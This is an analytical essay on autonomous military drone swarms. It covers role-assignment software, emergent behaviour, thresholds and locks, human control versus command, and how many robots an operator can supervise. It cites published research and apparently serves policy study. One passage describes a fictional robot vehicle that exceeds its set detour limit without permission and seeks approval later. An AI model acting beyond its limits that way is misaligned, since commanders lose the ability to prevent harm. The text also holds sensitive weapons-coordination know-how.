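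However, a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a system unpredictable. A pocket calculator can do far more than a trillion different sums, but each has a predictable answer. Most assignment software also gives the same plan whenever it processes the same scores in the same way. The plan is hard for a commander to predict because the scores will change and nobody knows exactly how.

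Often only a few arrangements are realistic. The three-drone example has six possible arrangements, and in the best one A searches, B relays and C strikes. If every score could be wrong by up to one point in either direction, and the software always finds the plan with the highest total, it could choose only the original plan or the one in which A relays, B strikes and C searches. The commander can therefore rule out a strike by A, but can't predict whether B or C will strike.

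The count also shrinks if units are interchangeable. If a commander has 20 identical drones and doesn't care which one does which job, only the number in each role matters, and there are 1,771 possible mixes. This helps less in a mosaic force, where one drone may carry a camera and another a warhead.

### Small changes that move every role

Suppose smoke drifts in front of A's camera and its search score falls from 8 to 6. The original plan is now worth 6 + 8 + 8 = 22. The plan in which A relays, B strikes and C searches is still worth 7 + 7 + 9 = 23, so the software switches to it. All three drones change roles, and the strike passes from C to B, although the scores for B and C have not changed.

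The quality of the plan barely changes, with the best available total falling gradually from 24 to 23 as the smoke thickens. The roles stay the same until A's score reaches 7, where the two plans tie, and then they all change at once. This is typical of software that looks for the highest total. A small change in one score can cause only a small change in the best total, but it can change every drone's role. The quality of the plan is therefore much easier to predict than which drone will fire.

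This sensitivity matters more because the scores are imprecise. A drone's search score depends on the weather, its battery and its estimate of where the target is. If A's score varies between 6.9 and 7.1, the software may swap all three roles back and forth for a gain of a tenth of a point. Each swap uses flying time that the scores may not include, and the striker may change between one time the commander checks the screen and the next.

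### Units that work from different information

The examples so far assume that every drone uses the same scores. Now suppose each drone works out the best plan for the whole team from its own copy of the table and takes the role this plan gives it. A's search score has fallen to 6, and the news has reached B but not C.

A and B follow the new plan, so A relays and B strikes. C still has the old scores, so it strikes too, and no drone searches. If the news has reached neither B nor C, A and B both relay, C strikes, and again no drone searches. Each drone's calculation is correct for the numbers it had, so an inspector who checked the drones one at a time would find no fault.

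The consensus step in CBBA removes such clashes only after the drones have finished exchanging messages, so designers have to decide whether a drone may fire before then.

Out-of-date information is normal in a swarm. Verbruggen explains that constant updates from every unit need a lot of bandwidth, while passing reports up through a leader takes time. Decentralised swarms avoid some of this traffic by letting each unit act on what it can sense or hear nearby, but this means each unit decides with incomplete information.

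The human operator has the same problem. Swarms can take a while to settle after a command, and an order that arrives before then may not have the effect the operator wanted. For example, repeatedly ordering a partly broken-up swarm to gather can break it up further. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that an operator sometimes does better to wait. As Verbruggen notes, this is highly counterintuitive, and waiting suits a search better than an attack in which seconds count.

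### Behaviour that no unit's rules state

A flock of starlings has a shape, although no starling is trying to make one. Scientists call this emergence, meaning that a pattern arises as many individuals respond to each other and their surroundings. Swarm designers value it because it lets simple, cheap drones do complicated things together, but nobody can work out the pattern from the rules each drone follows. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that engineers know what each robot can do because they built it, but that predicting the group's behavior becomes "incredibly difficult" once the robots coordinate in this way.

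Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, measured how abrupt such patterns can be. On 9 and 10 April 2025 they flew ten small quadcopters near Bordeaux, in gusts of up to 33 km/h. Each drone adjusted its course in response to only two neighbours. The attraction gain setting controlled how strongly it turned towards them, and the alignment gain setting controlled how strongly it copied their direction.

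The researchers held attraction steady and raised alignment in small steps. At low alignment, the drones milled about in a loose cluster, which the researchers call swarming. At high alignment, they flew in the same direction like a school of fish. The rules contain no instruction to do either. The group switched between the two behaviors within a narrow range of alignment settings, called the critical region, where the drones' agreement on direction fluctuated most and the group reacted most strongly to disturbances.

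In simulated flights, this region lay at alignment gains of about 0.05 to 0.075, and by 0.1 the drones had settled into a school. In the real flights, it ran from 0.1 to 0.2. An engineer who relied on the simulation and chose 0.1 would therefore have expected a steady school but got a group close to changing its behaviour. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the region's shift mainly to their simplified model of how a drone moves, and the extra noise in the real flights to wind, delayed messages and transmission errors.

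Group size also mattered. In simulation, a swarm of 20 drones needed about twice the alignment gain of a swarm of 10 to form a school, even though the rules for each drone were the same. In a force that expects to lose units and absorb new ones, a setting that suits the group at take-off may therefore not suit it after an hour of fighting.

When the researchers raised the alignment gain from 0.075 to 0.4, the drones formed a school in about 5 seconds, but when they lowered it again, the drones took about 15 seconds to loosen. This is probably because strong alignment forces drones into order, while disorder has to build up by itself. Within the critical region, suddenly raising the gain briefly made the drones less aligned.

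An enemy could exploit this. The researchers sent an eleventh drone straight at the swarm. In simulation, the alignment gain needed for a steady school rose from 0.1 to about 0.3 while the intruder approached, so a single outside drone could hold the swarm in a disordered state its operators had not chosen. In the real flights, the effect was visible but weaker, and the swarm regained order within 5 or 6 seconds.

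Verdoucq and colleagues see the critical region as an opportunity, since a group that reacts strongly can get out of the way quickly, but they accept that the same sensitivity leaves a swarm more exposed to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings. In their simulations, critical swarms recovered faster than schools. However, the intruder sharply reduced the smallest distance between drones in the critical region, whereas a school spread out by about a metre to let it pass.

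The experiment is good evidence that simple rules can produce abrupt changes in a real group of drones. However, it used only ten drones, with at least two runs of each scenario, and one measurement in the critical region doesn't fit the trend. The drones were also all of one type and depended on a ground station for commands. None of them changed roles, so the results don't show how often a role change would set off a sudden change in the group. They suggest that designers should look for sudden group changes in flight as well as in simulation.

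### What steadier roles cost

Armed forces can make a swarm more predictable by giving up some of its flexibility. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare several ways of organising a swarm. When a single robot receives detailed human commands and hands out the tasks, the operator can foresee more of what will happen, but an enemy who destroys that robot can cripple the swarm unless another can take over. When the whole swarm receives a general goal and works out the rest, including who takes which role after losses, it is more resilient but harder to predict. They base this ranking on their research and interviews, and do not measure how much predictability a force gains for each loss of resilience.

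A more modest remedy is a switching threshold, which makes the software keep the current roles unless a new plan is better by a set amount. With a threshold of 2 points, the smoke in front of A's camera no longer changes the roles, because the new plan is better by only 1. The table shows the three drones as the smoke thickens and then clears.

| A's search score | Striker without a threshold | Striker with a threshold of 2 | Points lost to the threshold |
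|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | C | C | 0 |
| 6 | B | C | 1 |
| 4 | B | B | 0 |
| 6 | B | B | 0 |
| 8 | C | B | 1 |

The threshold reduces the number of role changes from two to one, and the loss is always less than 2 points. The loss may look larger if the scores are read as chances of success in tenths and every step has to succeed. Keeping the old roles when A's score first falls to 6 then gives the attack a 38% chance of success instead of 44%.

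The threshold makes surprising switches less frequent but, less obviously, it also makes the software's current state harder to explain. With the threshold, A's score is 8 at both the start and the end, yet C strikes at the start and B strikes at the end. For C to get the strike back, A's score would have to rise to 9, higher than it was before the smoke arrived. A commander who knows all the current scores therefore can no longer work out the roles without also knowing what happened earlier.

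Larger forces also need larger thresholds. The two competing plans for three drones have no pairing of drone and role in common, so comparing them involves six scores. If each score is wrong by half a point, the errors can shift the comparison by up to 3 points, which exceeds a threshold of 2. For two such plans with 20 drones, the errors can shift it by up to 20 points. Independent errors usually partly cancel out, so designers wouldn't have to plan for the worst case, but a threshold that works for a small team may be too low for a large one.

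A commander can also lock some roles. If only C may strike, the software can still swap the other two drones, and the commander knows which weapon will hit the target. In the smoke example, this lock lowers the plan's score by 1 point, as the threshold does. If damage cuts C's strike score from 8 to 3, the loss grows to 4 points, because the best plan scores 19 with the lock and 23 without it. If the enemy shoots C down, no drone can strike until a person lifts the lock, even though B could do so fairly well.

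Locks make a large force much easier to review. If 5 of the 20 units always strike and the other 15 share the remaining three roles, the number of arrangements falls from 1.1 trillion to about 14 million. That is still too many for a person to read through, but a commander who mainly wants to know which units can fire has a list of five.

Playbooks go further and fix whole patterns of behaviour in advance. The operator picks a pattern from a library, as a basketball coach calls a play. Verbruggen mentions work on playbooks at the US Naval Postgraduate School and expects them to be the most common way of controlling swarms in battle. She objects that a playbook reflects the intentions of its designers, who aren't there when the situation changes. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli make a similar point about events that no play covers. A force that often met such events would lose much of the benefit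 expected from recombination.

Limits on area and time restrict where and when units can act without changing their roles. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, calls for such limits because mobile autonomous weapons make it harder for an operator to predict where and when an attack will happen. A drone that flies at 60 km/h for 30 minutes could end up anywhere within 30 kilometres of its starting point, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Limiting the flight to 10 minutes, a third of the time, reduces the area to a ninth, or about 310 square kilometres. Confining the drone to a box measuring 10 by 10 kilometres reduces it to 100 square kilometres.

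The drawback is that targets can leave the box. A missile launcher that starts in the middle and drives straight out at 40 km/h is outside it in seven and a half minutes. Other people can also enter the box, and a bus that drives in is at greater risk than one outside. Drones also need a way to locate the edge. In the French experiment, an electronic boundary kept the drones inside the permitted space, using satellite positioning that a ground station corrected to within about 10 centimetres. Drones under GPS jamming would need another way to find the boundary, or an instruction to stop when they lose their position.

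Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program obeys a rule in every case its model covers, so a proof can cover a trillion arrangements without checking each one. Verbruggen reports that such methods weren't common in swarm engineering in 2019, when much of the programming was still ad hoc. She also writes that engineers can't determine how a swarm will behave by checking its members' programs. Mathematical models of the whole swarm often fail in practice because messages aren't synchronized, designers build in some randomness, and no unit has information about the state of the entire group.

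That conclusion doesn't hold for every property of a group. Choi and colleagues proved that CBBA never assigns the same task to two units, provided the network is connected, and that is a property of the group. Some rules are easier to prove because checking each drone separately is enough. If no drone can fire outside the box, the group can't either. "Only one drone fires" is harder to guarantee because drones can work from different scores, as B and C did. Designers could create a single permission to fire that passes from drone to drone, and prove that it can't be copied. But if the enemy shoots down the drone that holds it, the team can't fire until a person issues another.

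The rules that engineers can prove a swarm will follow therefore tend to be prohibitions. Proving that it will do something useful, such as stay together under attack, is much harder because the outcome depends on the wind, the enemy and everything else the model leaves out.

### Confusing the enemy but not the commander

Clark and colleagues want an enemy to see a mosaic force without understanding it, which seems to conflict with the commander's need to understand it. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of US military and technical documents, argues that this conflict is inherent, because engineers who copy a natural swarm's ability to adapt also copy its tendency to do unexpected things. He finds that military thinking has moved towards looser, less direct command in response, to avoid governing the swarm too much or too little.

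In principle, a force can be predictable to its own headquarters but not to the enemy. For example, an army can pick its patrol routes at random and keep the list secret. A mosaic force can't list its roles in advance, because they depend on what the drones find and which of them survive. Its commander learns about many changes only after they happen, and the enemy may be watching the same drones.

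Proponents of swarms can reply that a commander has never needed to predict every movement. When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 tiny drones released from a military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but none existed because the drones chose their paths in flight. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, planners had to shift from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box", meaning an assigned area. They add that the military already uses boxes, since fighter crews on some missions search an assigned area for targets not yet located. The commander has to know where the force can go, how long it can stay, what it can attack and how much damage it can do.

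This is a good reply for a search by unarmed drones, but for an attack it works only if the limits cover everything that matters about the result. Suppose C carries a 2-kilogram warhead and B a 10-kilogram one, and the target is parked beside a block of flats. The commander approves the plan with C as the striker. Smoke then reaches A's camera, the roles change, and B becomes the striker. The role change looks like an internal detail because B attacks the same target inside the same box at the same time, but the explosion is five times as large.

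The commander could have prevented this by limiting the effect while leaving the roles open, for example by forbidding any warhead above 2 kilograms near the flats. The software would then have kept C as the striker and chosen a plan worth 22 instead of 23. But somebody would have had to think of the limit before the drones took off, and know that B and C carry different warheads.

Limits known only to the commander don't make a swarm more predictable to anyone else. Verbruggen warns that if operators struggle to tell what their own swarm is doing, an opponent will find it harder still, and may be unable to tell whether the drones are armed or only watching. A reconnaissance swarm that strays across a border could look like the start of an attack. A government could reassure its neighbours by announcing a line that its armed drones will not cross, but the enemy would then know where it could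 safely place missile launchers.

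## The points at which a person decides

A commander who wants to keep a large warhead away from a block of flats can act when giving the order, choosing the drones, setting the mission's limits, or deciding whether to approve the attack. The commander usually has better information at the later points but can change less by then.

Suppose an enemy missile launcher is hiding near a small town, and a commander wants to destroy it. Drones A, B and C are available, with the same scores as before. B carries a 10-kilogram warhead and C a 2-kilogram one. A neighbouring unit has a fourth drone, D, with a better camera than the other three.

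### Before take-off

The commander starts by writing the task order, knowing why the launcher matters and roughly where it is, but not where it will be parked or who will be near it. Nearly every option is still open, including asking for surveillance instead of a strike, or waiting until night, when fewer people are outside. But superiors have already made the launcher a priority, and engineers have settled what an order can contain. If the form has no field for bystanders, the commander has to find another way to mention the flats. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war.

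Next, the commander chooses which drones the software may use. Knowing what each drone carries and who else wants it, the commander leaves D with its own unit, which needs it that afternoon. This is reasonable, but it limits how good a picture of the target anyone will get, since the software takes bids only from the drones the commander chose. That list can also shrink without the commander's involvement. In *A Tactical Command Approach to Human Control of Vehicle Swarms*, Beal (2012) proposed that software should take over any vehicle that needs fuel or repairs and send it for servicing, without asking the officer in charge. The officer would have to give orders that still work when some vehicles are missing.

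The commander can also set limits in advance on area, time, targets and weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control, which a person exercises when the problem arises. Prior control leaves more time to think but relies on older information. For example, if the commander bans large warheads near flats, the software can apply the ban only to flats on its map, so a block built after the map was made gets no protection.

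The software then offers three courses of action, each showing which drone would search, relay and strike. The commander cannot see the plans that the software left out. The three shown are half of the six ways to fill the roles. If D had been on the list, there would have been 24 ways, and the commander would have seen an eighth of them. The plans shown depend on a scoring rule that somebody else wrote, possibly years earlier.

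### After take-off

The commander picks the plan in which C strikes. Twenty minutes later, smoke drifts in front of A's camera, and the software calculates the same swap as before, with C searching and B striking. It could ask for approval first, go ahead unless someone objects within 15 seconds, or make the change and report it afterwards. Asking first gives a person the most control, but A has to keep searching through smoke until someone answers, and in a large force the requests could arrive faster than anyone can read them. A request is far more useful if it states that the warhead will be five times as large, rather than only that three drones will change roles.

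Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made, but it may not do anything on its own that influences the outcome. This principle could help to separate important role changes from trivial ones. Under it, the software can swap two identical relays without approval, but a person must approve replacing a 2-kilogram warhead with a 10-kilogram one beside a block of flats. Changing the sensor can matter just as much if only one of the two cameras can tell a launcher from a lorry.

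Suppose the software makes the change and only reports it. C finds the launcher, and an operator receives a request to approve an attack by B. The operator has a live picture of the launcher, the street and the flats, which is better information than anyone had before. But the drones are already in position, and in the simplest arrangement the operator can only accept or refuse. DARPA's CODE programme developed software for groups of uncrewed aircraft. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the aircraft recommend actions, and the supervisor can approve or reject them, but can also send the group to collect more data.

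The operator may still be able to stop the attack after approving it. Suppose B is two kilometres from the launcher and flies at 60 km/h, so it needs two minutes to get there. The picture arrives 5 seconds late, the operator takes 10 seconds to notice a bus and react, and B takes 5 seconds to receive the order and turn away. The operator therefore can't save a bus that appears in the last 20 seconds, when B is within about 330 metres of the launcher.

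To stop a strike, the operator has to cancel the task itself, and the order has to reach every drone that might take it over. If the operator calls off only drone B, auction software may treat B as unavailable and give the strike to drone C.

### What an approval leaves out

The operator who approves B's attack makes a real decision, because refusing would spare the launcher, but the operator did not choose the sensor or the weapon. The commander's choice that morning left D without a camera, and C and B have their roles because of the smoke.

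The original plan, with C's smaller warhead but a view through smoke, was still available and scored 22 points to the selected plan's 23. Commanders would disagree about whether to accept a worse picture of the target in exchange for a smaller explosion. The software chose between the plans, and the operator may never learn that there was an alternative.

Staff narrowed commanders' choices in this way long before software did. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that a targeting specialist who nominates one target over others affects which targets reach the commander. However, a commander can ask a staff officer what she left out and why. Designers could offer something similar by showing the recommended plan beside the best plan that uses a different striker, along with the difference in score. The software would only have to rerun the calculation with B excluded from the strike.

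Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a team led by researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, warn that software which generates recommendations may unintentionally limit human oversight. They describe a common premise of the debate about autonomous weapons, that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have acceptable control. The operator in the launcher mission would meet this standard for the target, at least if she studies the picture before approving, but not for the weapon if nobody told her about the warheads.

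### Turning intent into orders

So far, the software has worked from the order the commander meant to give. Suppose the commander instead says, "Find the launcher and take it out before it moves, but stay away from the flats." The software has to turn this into coordinates, deadlines, scores and limits. "Before it moves" could mean a strict deadline or just that the task is urgent. "Stay away from the flats" could mean that no drone should fly near them or that no explosion should reach them. If the software uses the first meaning, B can approach from the other side and still use its large warhead, even though the blast could reach the flats.

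Ekelhof and Persi Paoli explain that ordinary language is much less precise than the mathematics behind a swarm's behaviour, so it is hard to translate between the two. When they wrote in 2020, a swarm could follow an order to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, but only after programmers had defined "red thing" and "protective boundary".

People leave a lot out of their orders because other people can fill it in. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) discusses the paratroopers who landed scattered across Normandy on D-Day, and gives "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" as an example of simple guidance that can work in such conditions. Soldiers would have understood that this didn't include French farmers, who weren't dressed like them either, but somebody has to write that exception down for a drone.

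In 2012, Beal thought it unreasonable to expect vehicles to handle an order such as "take that hill" any time soon. He considered "spread out and advance 200 meters" feasible, because it only changes the vehicles' spacing and position. "Engage targets by squads" sounds just as simple, but an officer who gave that order would be letting software choose the targets. Beal suggests that the software could split the vehicles into groups, run a target-selection program for each and make sure that the groups pick different targets. Some orders are clear but don't fit the terrain. Boats in Boston Harbor, for example, can't always form a triangle, because islands and peninsulas get in the way.

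Older software would probably have rejected an order like "take that hill" because nobody had defined that command. A language model can turn it into a plausible task order with exact coordinates and limits, some of which may be guesses. The commander then has to notice any wrong numbers in an order that looks complete.

Even an order that contains numbers can be ambiguous. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) describe a fictional mission in which a robot vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. In a spoken order, the commander tells it to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the total expected travel time. Taken literally, this requires the vehicle to send a message but not to get permission. Yet Hepworth and colleagues later treat 5% as the most the vehicle may add without permission. It is also unclear what the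 vehicle should compare the new time with. If it compares each detour with its latest estimate, three detours of 4% each would make the journey about 12% longer without triggering a message.

Armies have ways of catching misunderstandings before an operation. Madison and colleagues describe confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and back briefings, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out. The robot vehicle in the fictional mission also gives a back briefing. A language model's restatement is weak evidence, because the model can repeat an order fluently and still have written something else into the task order. A detailed plan is better evidence if a conventional program produces it directly from the task order. Such a plan could show the commander, for example, that B may still use its 10-kilogram warhead next to the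 flats.

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* relayed a Bloomberg report in which several US defence officials stressed that generative AI should translate commands and not control how drones behave. The competition is for orchestrator software, and its later phases include finding and eventually engaging targets. OpenAI, which takes part through its partner Applied Intuition, limited its own role to functions such as voice control. Its technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or select targets. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working together on the entire project.

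The officials' rule has a clear advantage because a person or a checking program can inspect the written order for translation mistakes before take-off, while a model that steers drones can make new mistakes throughout the flight. But a model that only translates orders can still help choose the weapon. Suppose it turns "stay away from the flats" into a penalty for using B's warhead. If the penalty is half a point, B still gets the strike after the smoke arrives, by 22.5 points to 22. If the penalty is 2 points, C gets it, by 22 to 21.

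### Where a person can step in

How much a person can change after take-off also depends on how the drones divide the work. Scharre describes four models, from most to least centralised. The table shows what a person could do under each.

| Model | How the drones divide the work | What a person can do during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects all reports and gives each drone its task | Review the whole plan before it goes out, or change one drone's task |
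| Hierarchical | Squad leaders direct their own drones and follow higher-level controllers | Redirect one squad and leave the others alone |
| Consensus | The drones vote or bid until they agree | Change priorities or limits, or review the agreed plan before the drones act on it |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to what the others do | Change the goal or the drones' preferences |

A central planner gives a person the most ways to step in, but it needs the bandwidth to collect reports from every drone and send instructions back. Consensus can work with less bandwidth, and emergent coordination needs no direct messages between drones. The drones that cope best with jamming are therefore the hardest for a person to direct in detail.

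Emergent coordination never produces a plan for a person to approve. Scharre suggests that a person could instead place simulated "pheromones" on a map to attract drones to targets and repel them from threats. In the launcher mission, this might keep the drones away from the flats, but the commander still wouldn't know which drone would strike.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli instead separate the orders people give, the architecture that determines which robots receive them, and the way the robots coordinate to carry them out. Their four architectures are central control, hierarchical control, ensemble-level control (in which a person broadcasts one order to the whole swarm), and behavioural control (which works like a playbook stored on every robot). They treat consensus and emergence as methods of coordination, which designers could in theory combine with any of the four architectures.

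This division is more useful for finding where a person decides, because it shows that a swarm can accept human orders at one level and decide everything below that level itself. For example, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an operator who chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack, while the swarm picks the attacking unit by criteria such as distance and payload. In the launcher mission, payload is the criterion the commander cares about. With behavioural control, the operator could switch the team from searching to tracking, but the operator could ask for a smaller warhead only if somebody had already programmed a behaviour that uses one.

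Designers can also have the system switch between models during a mission. The three drones could bid for search areas among themselves, then hand over to a central planner before any strike so that a person can review it. Scharre suggests dividing the work by function if it is too much for one person. One person could monitor the vehicles' condition, another set goals, and a third approve risky actions such as the use of force. This would make each job easier, but the person who approves an attack would have even less influence over how it came about.

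### Control or command

People who agree about how these systems work can still disagree about where human judgement belongs. Supporters of meaningful human control want people to understand and influence each use of force well enough to be responsible for it, which usually means making judgements close to the attack. Hepworth and colleagues instead propose "meaningful human command", a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. The idea builds on mission command, the military practice in which a commander sets a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine would likewise act on its own within tested and certified limits. Devitt suggested writing directives for autonomous weapons in advance, much as patients leave instructions about future medical care.

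Hepworth and colleagues object that human control depends on conditions that an enemy will try to destroy. A supervisor needs a communications link, which the enemy can jam, and enough time to understand what is happening. A force that waits for approval loses much of the speed that made autonomy attractive. If an operator approves an attack in a hurry and on poor information, the approval adds little except someone to blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues defend human control but recognise the same danger. Human judgement also does not guarantee a good decision. Madison and colleagues cite the 2015 US bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people after US forces mistook the hospital for a Taliban target.

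Defenders of human control can reply that it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make as many moral decisions as possible in advance, and to use real-time control for last-minute adjustments. They cite Goalkeeper, a naval system that can fire on its own at incoming missiles. Crews let it do so only in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm.

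They also had eight soldiers try out a mission with robots in virtual reality. Several thought human control was important but didn't want to have to approve many of the robots' activities. Participants felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. A simulator trial this small gives some indication of what soldiers want, but it can't show whether control in advance works in combat.

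This defence makes human control more practical but also harder to distinguish from command. When a crew selects a ship and fires a guided torpedo that hits it, the torpedo only carries out the crew's decision. This is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain type of ship by its sound, and even less clear for an uncrewed vessel instructed to attack whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that they can't define the boundary precisely and leave it to expert judgement.

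A more basic problem for human command is that machines lack much of what makes mission command work between people. A lieutenant understands what an order is for, can recognise a situation that nobody foresaw and has to answer for what she does. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines and that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding in this setting. They still count shared understanding among the principles that machines can meet, but only in the sense that the commander can be confident in how the machine performs.

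In the fictional rescue, a fallen tree blocks the vehicle's way to the hospital. A detour would add 7% to the journey, more than the 5% limit, and the vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it when the message arrives. This is probably the right result for an ambulance, because waiting could kill the patient. An armed drone that behaved the same way would attack outside its limits and ask for approval later, when a refusal could no longer prevent the harm. The story is an illustration and contains no attack, so it is not evidence that the approach is suitable for strikes.

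Hepworth and colleagues could reply that a commander is free to set stricter limits for a strike. Besides relying on the machine's understanding, they expect constraints, certification and joint training to keep its choices close to what the commander would accept, and they want people to stay accountable through the existing chain of command. This is fairly convincing for a single vehicle on a task that its makers have tested, but less so for a team that changes roles, because the team can exceed a limit that each drone obeys. For example, if each drone may use up to 2 kilograms of explosive near the flats, two drones working from different information could both strike and set off 4 kilograms without either breaking the rule.

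Both positions allow a commander to set limits in advance. They disagree mainly about what a machine may do when it reaches a limit and can't contact anyone. There is a good case for letting it continue if it is working as a search vehicle, a relay or an ambulance. The case for making it wait is stronger when it is about to attack, or when a role change would bring in a larger warhead or a worse camera. But a target can escape during the wait. A launcher that drives off at 40 km/h is two kilometres away after three minutes, and it can still fire its missiles.

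## How much one person can supervise and check

In the launcher mission, one operator had one role change to understand and one request to answer. A mosaic force could have dozens of drones and several requests waiting at once. How many units one person can manage depends mainly on how often each unit needs attention and for how long. A person may manage more units than they can check, because someone who approves every plan unread can keep up with almost any number.

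### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of uncrewed units that one person can supervise effectively fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe how to measure it and relate it to how long a robot can work alone and how long a person needs to deal with it. The usual formula is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a unit can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long a person needs to bring the unit back to that level. Suppose a drone can search alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator can give nine other drones 30 seconds each, so the fan-out is 270/30 + 1 = 10.

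This operator is always busy supervising ten drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, the operator could supervise only seven drones.

The formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time, $WT$, to the interaction time:

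$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If each drone waits 30 seconds before the operator gets to it, the answer falls to 270/60 + 1 = 5.5, so the operator can manage five drones. Cummings and Mitchell intend this as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

A drone may wait because it is in a queue or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The second delay comes from a loss of situational awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. To compare the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones started with a plan, which the participants had to change when something unexpected happened.

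Each participant used one of four displays. One listed the schedule as text, another drew it as a timeline, and a third added computer advice on avoiding busy periods. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for participants to notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds in queues. Some participants forgot to fire at a target or let a drone fly into a dangerous area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waiting times into the formula for the harder sessions, the predicted capacity fell by up to 67%. Even with automatic firing, it fell by 36%. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are weak evidence, but the finding that people lost track of just four highly automated drones is stronger.

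More recent work suggests that the usual formulas are still too generous. In the study reported in *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could manage. The paper splits neglect time into how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. If a drone can search alone for 270 seconds but a distrustful operator checks it every 120, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5. An overconfident operator who leaves it for 400 seconds has a higher calculated fan-out, but each drone then performs badly for 130 seconds.

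### Units that depend on each other

These formulas fit identical vehicles that work independently, because each vehicle then has its own neglect time. In a mosaic force, a drone can need attention because of something that happened to another drone. When smoke drifted in front of A's camera, all three drones changed roles, although B and C were working perfectly.

This makes the operator's work grow faster than the size of the force. Suppose each drone develops a fault, is lost or has its view blocked once every 45 minutes on average, and that each such event changes the team's roles. A team of ten then changes roles every 270 seconds on average, and a team of twenty every 135 seconds. If checking a new plan takes 9 seconds per drone, the operator of ten drones needs 90 seconds, a third of the average time between changes. The operator of twenty needs 180 seconds but has only 135. Doubling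 the team quadruples the work, whereas with independent drones it would only double it.

On the other hand, a person can direct many drones with one order. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently, but more slowly if one command covers several. If one 30-second order directs five drones, each drone takes 6 seconds of the operator's time, and the basic formula gives a fan-out of 270/6 + 1 = 46.

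*A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*, by Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, applies the idea to a game in which two players try to surround each other's swarms. Players draw on a touchscreen where their drones should gather and what they should avoid. The same drawing works for 6, 12 or 24 drones, and it makes no difference which drone ends up where. That is fine in the game because all the drones are identical, but it would not suit a commander who needs C's small warhead rather than B's large one beside the block of flats.

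Published limits vary widely, partly because researchers ask operators to do different things. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. In a simulated search, Olsen and Wood found that adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) indicates that some tasks have no such plateau, at least with the large swarms of very simple robots it used. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) quotes an operator from a series of 16 real search-and-rescue missions who thought four robots would be the limit for half an hour's work. A published limit therefore means little without a description of what the operator has to decide about each unit.

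### One commander and a hundred robots

Some of the most detailed field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held its final exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

They belonged to one of the programme's two teams. Its swarms of real and simulated robots, some flying and some wheeled, searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for civilians, hostile fighters and explosives. Two people took turns as commander, using a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Most of the robots went out under a mission plan prepared in advance. The commander could then order a task, such as watching a building, and software would pick nearby robots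 with the right equipment.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of its 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, indicated overload.

The overload often depended more on what was going wrong than on the size of the swarm. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during a network failure, while the commander was trying to send orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, some of the real drones fell in high winds. The commander could not recall the rest until the system was receiving their positions again.

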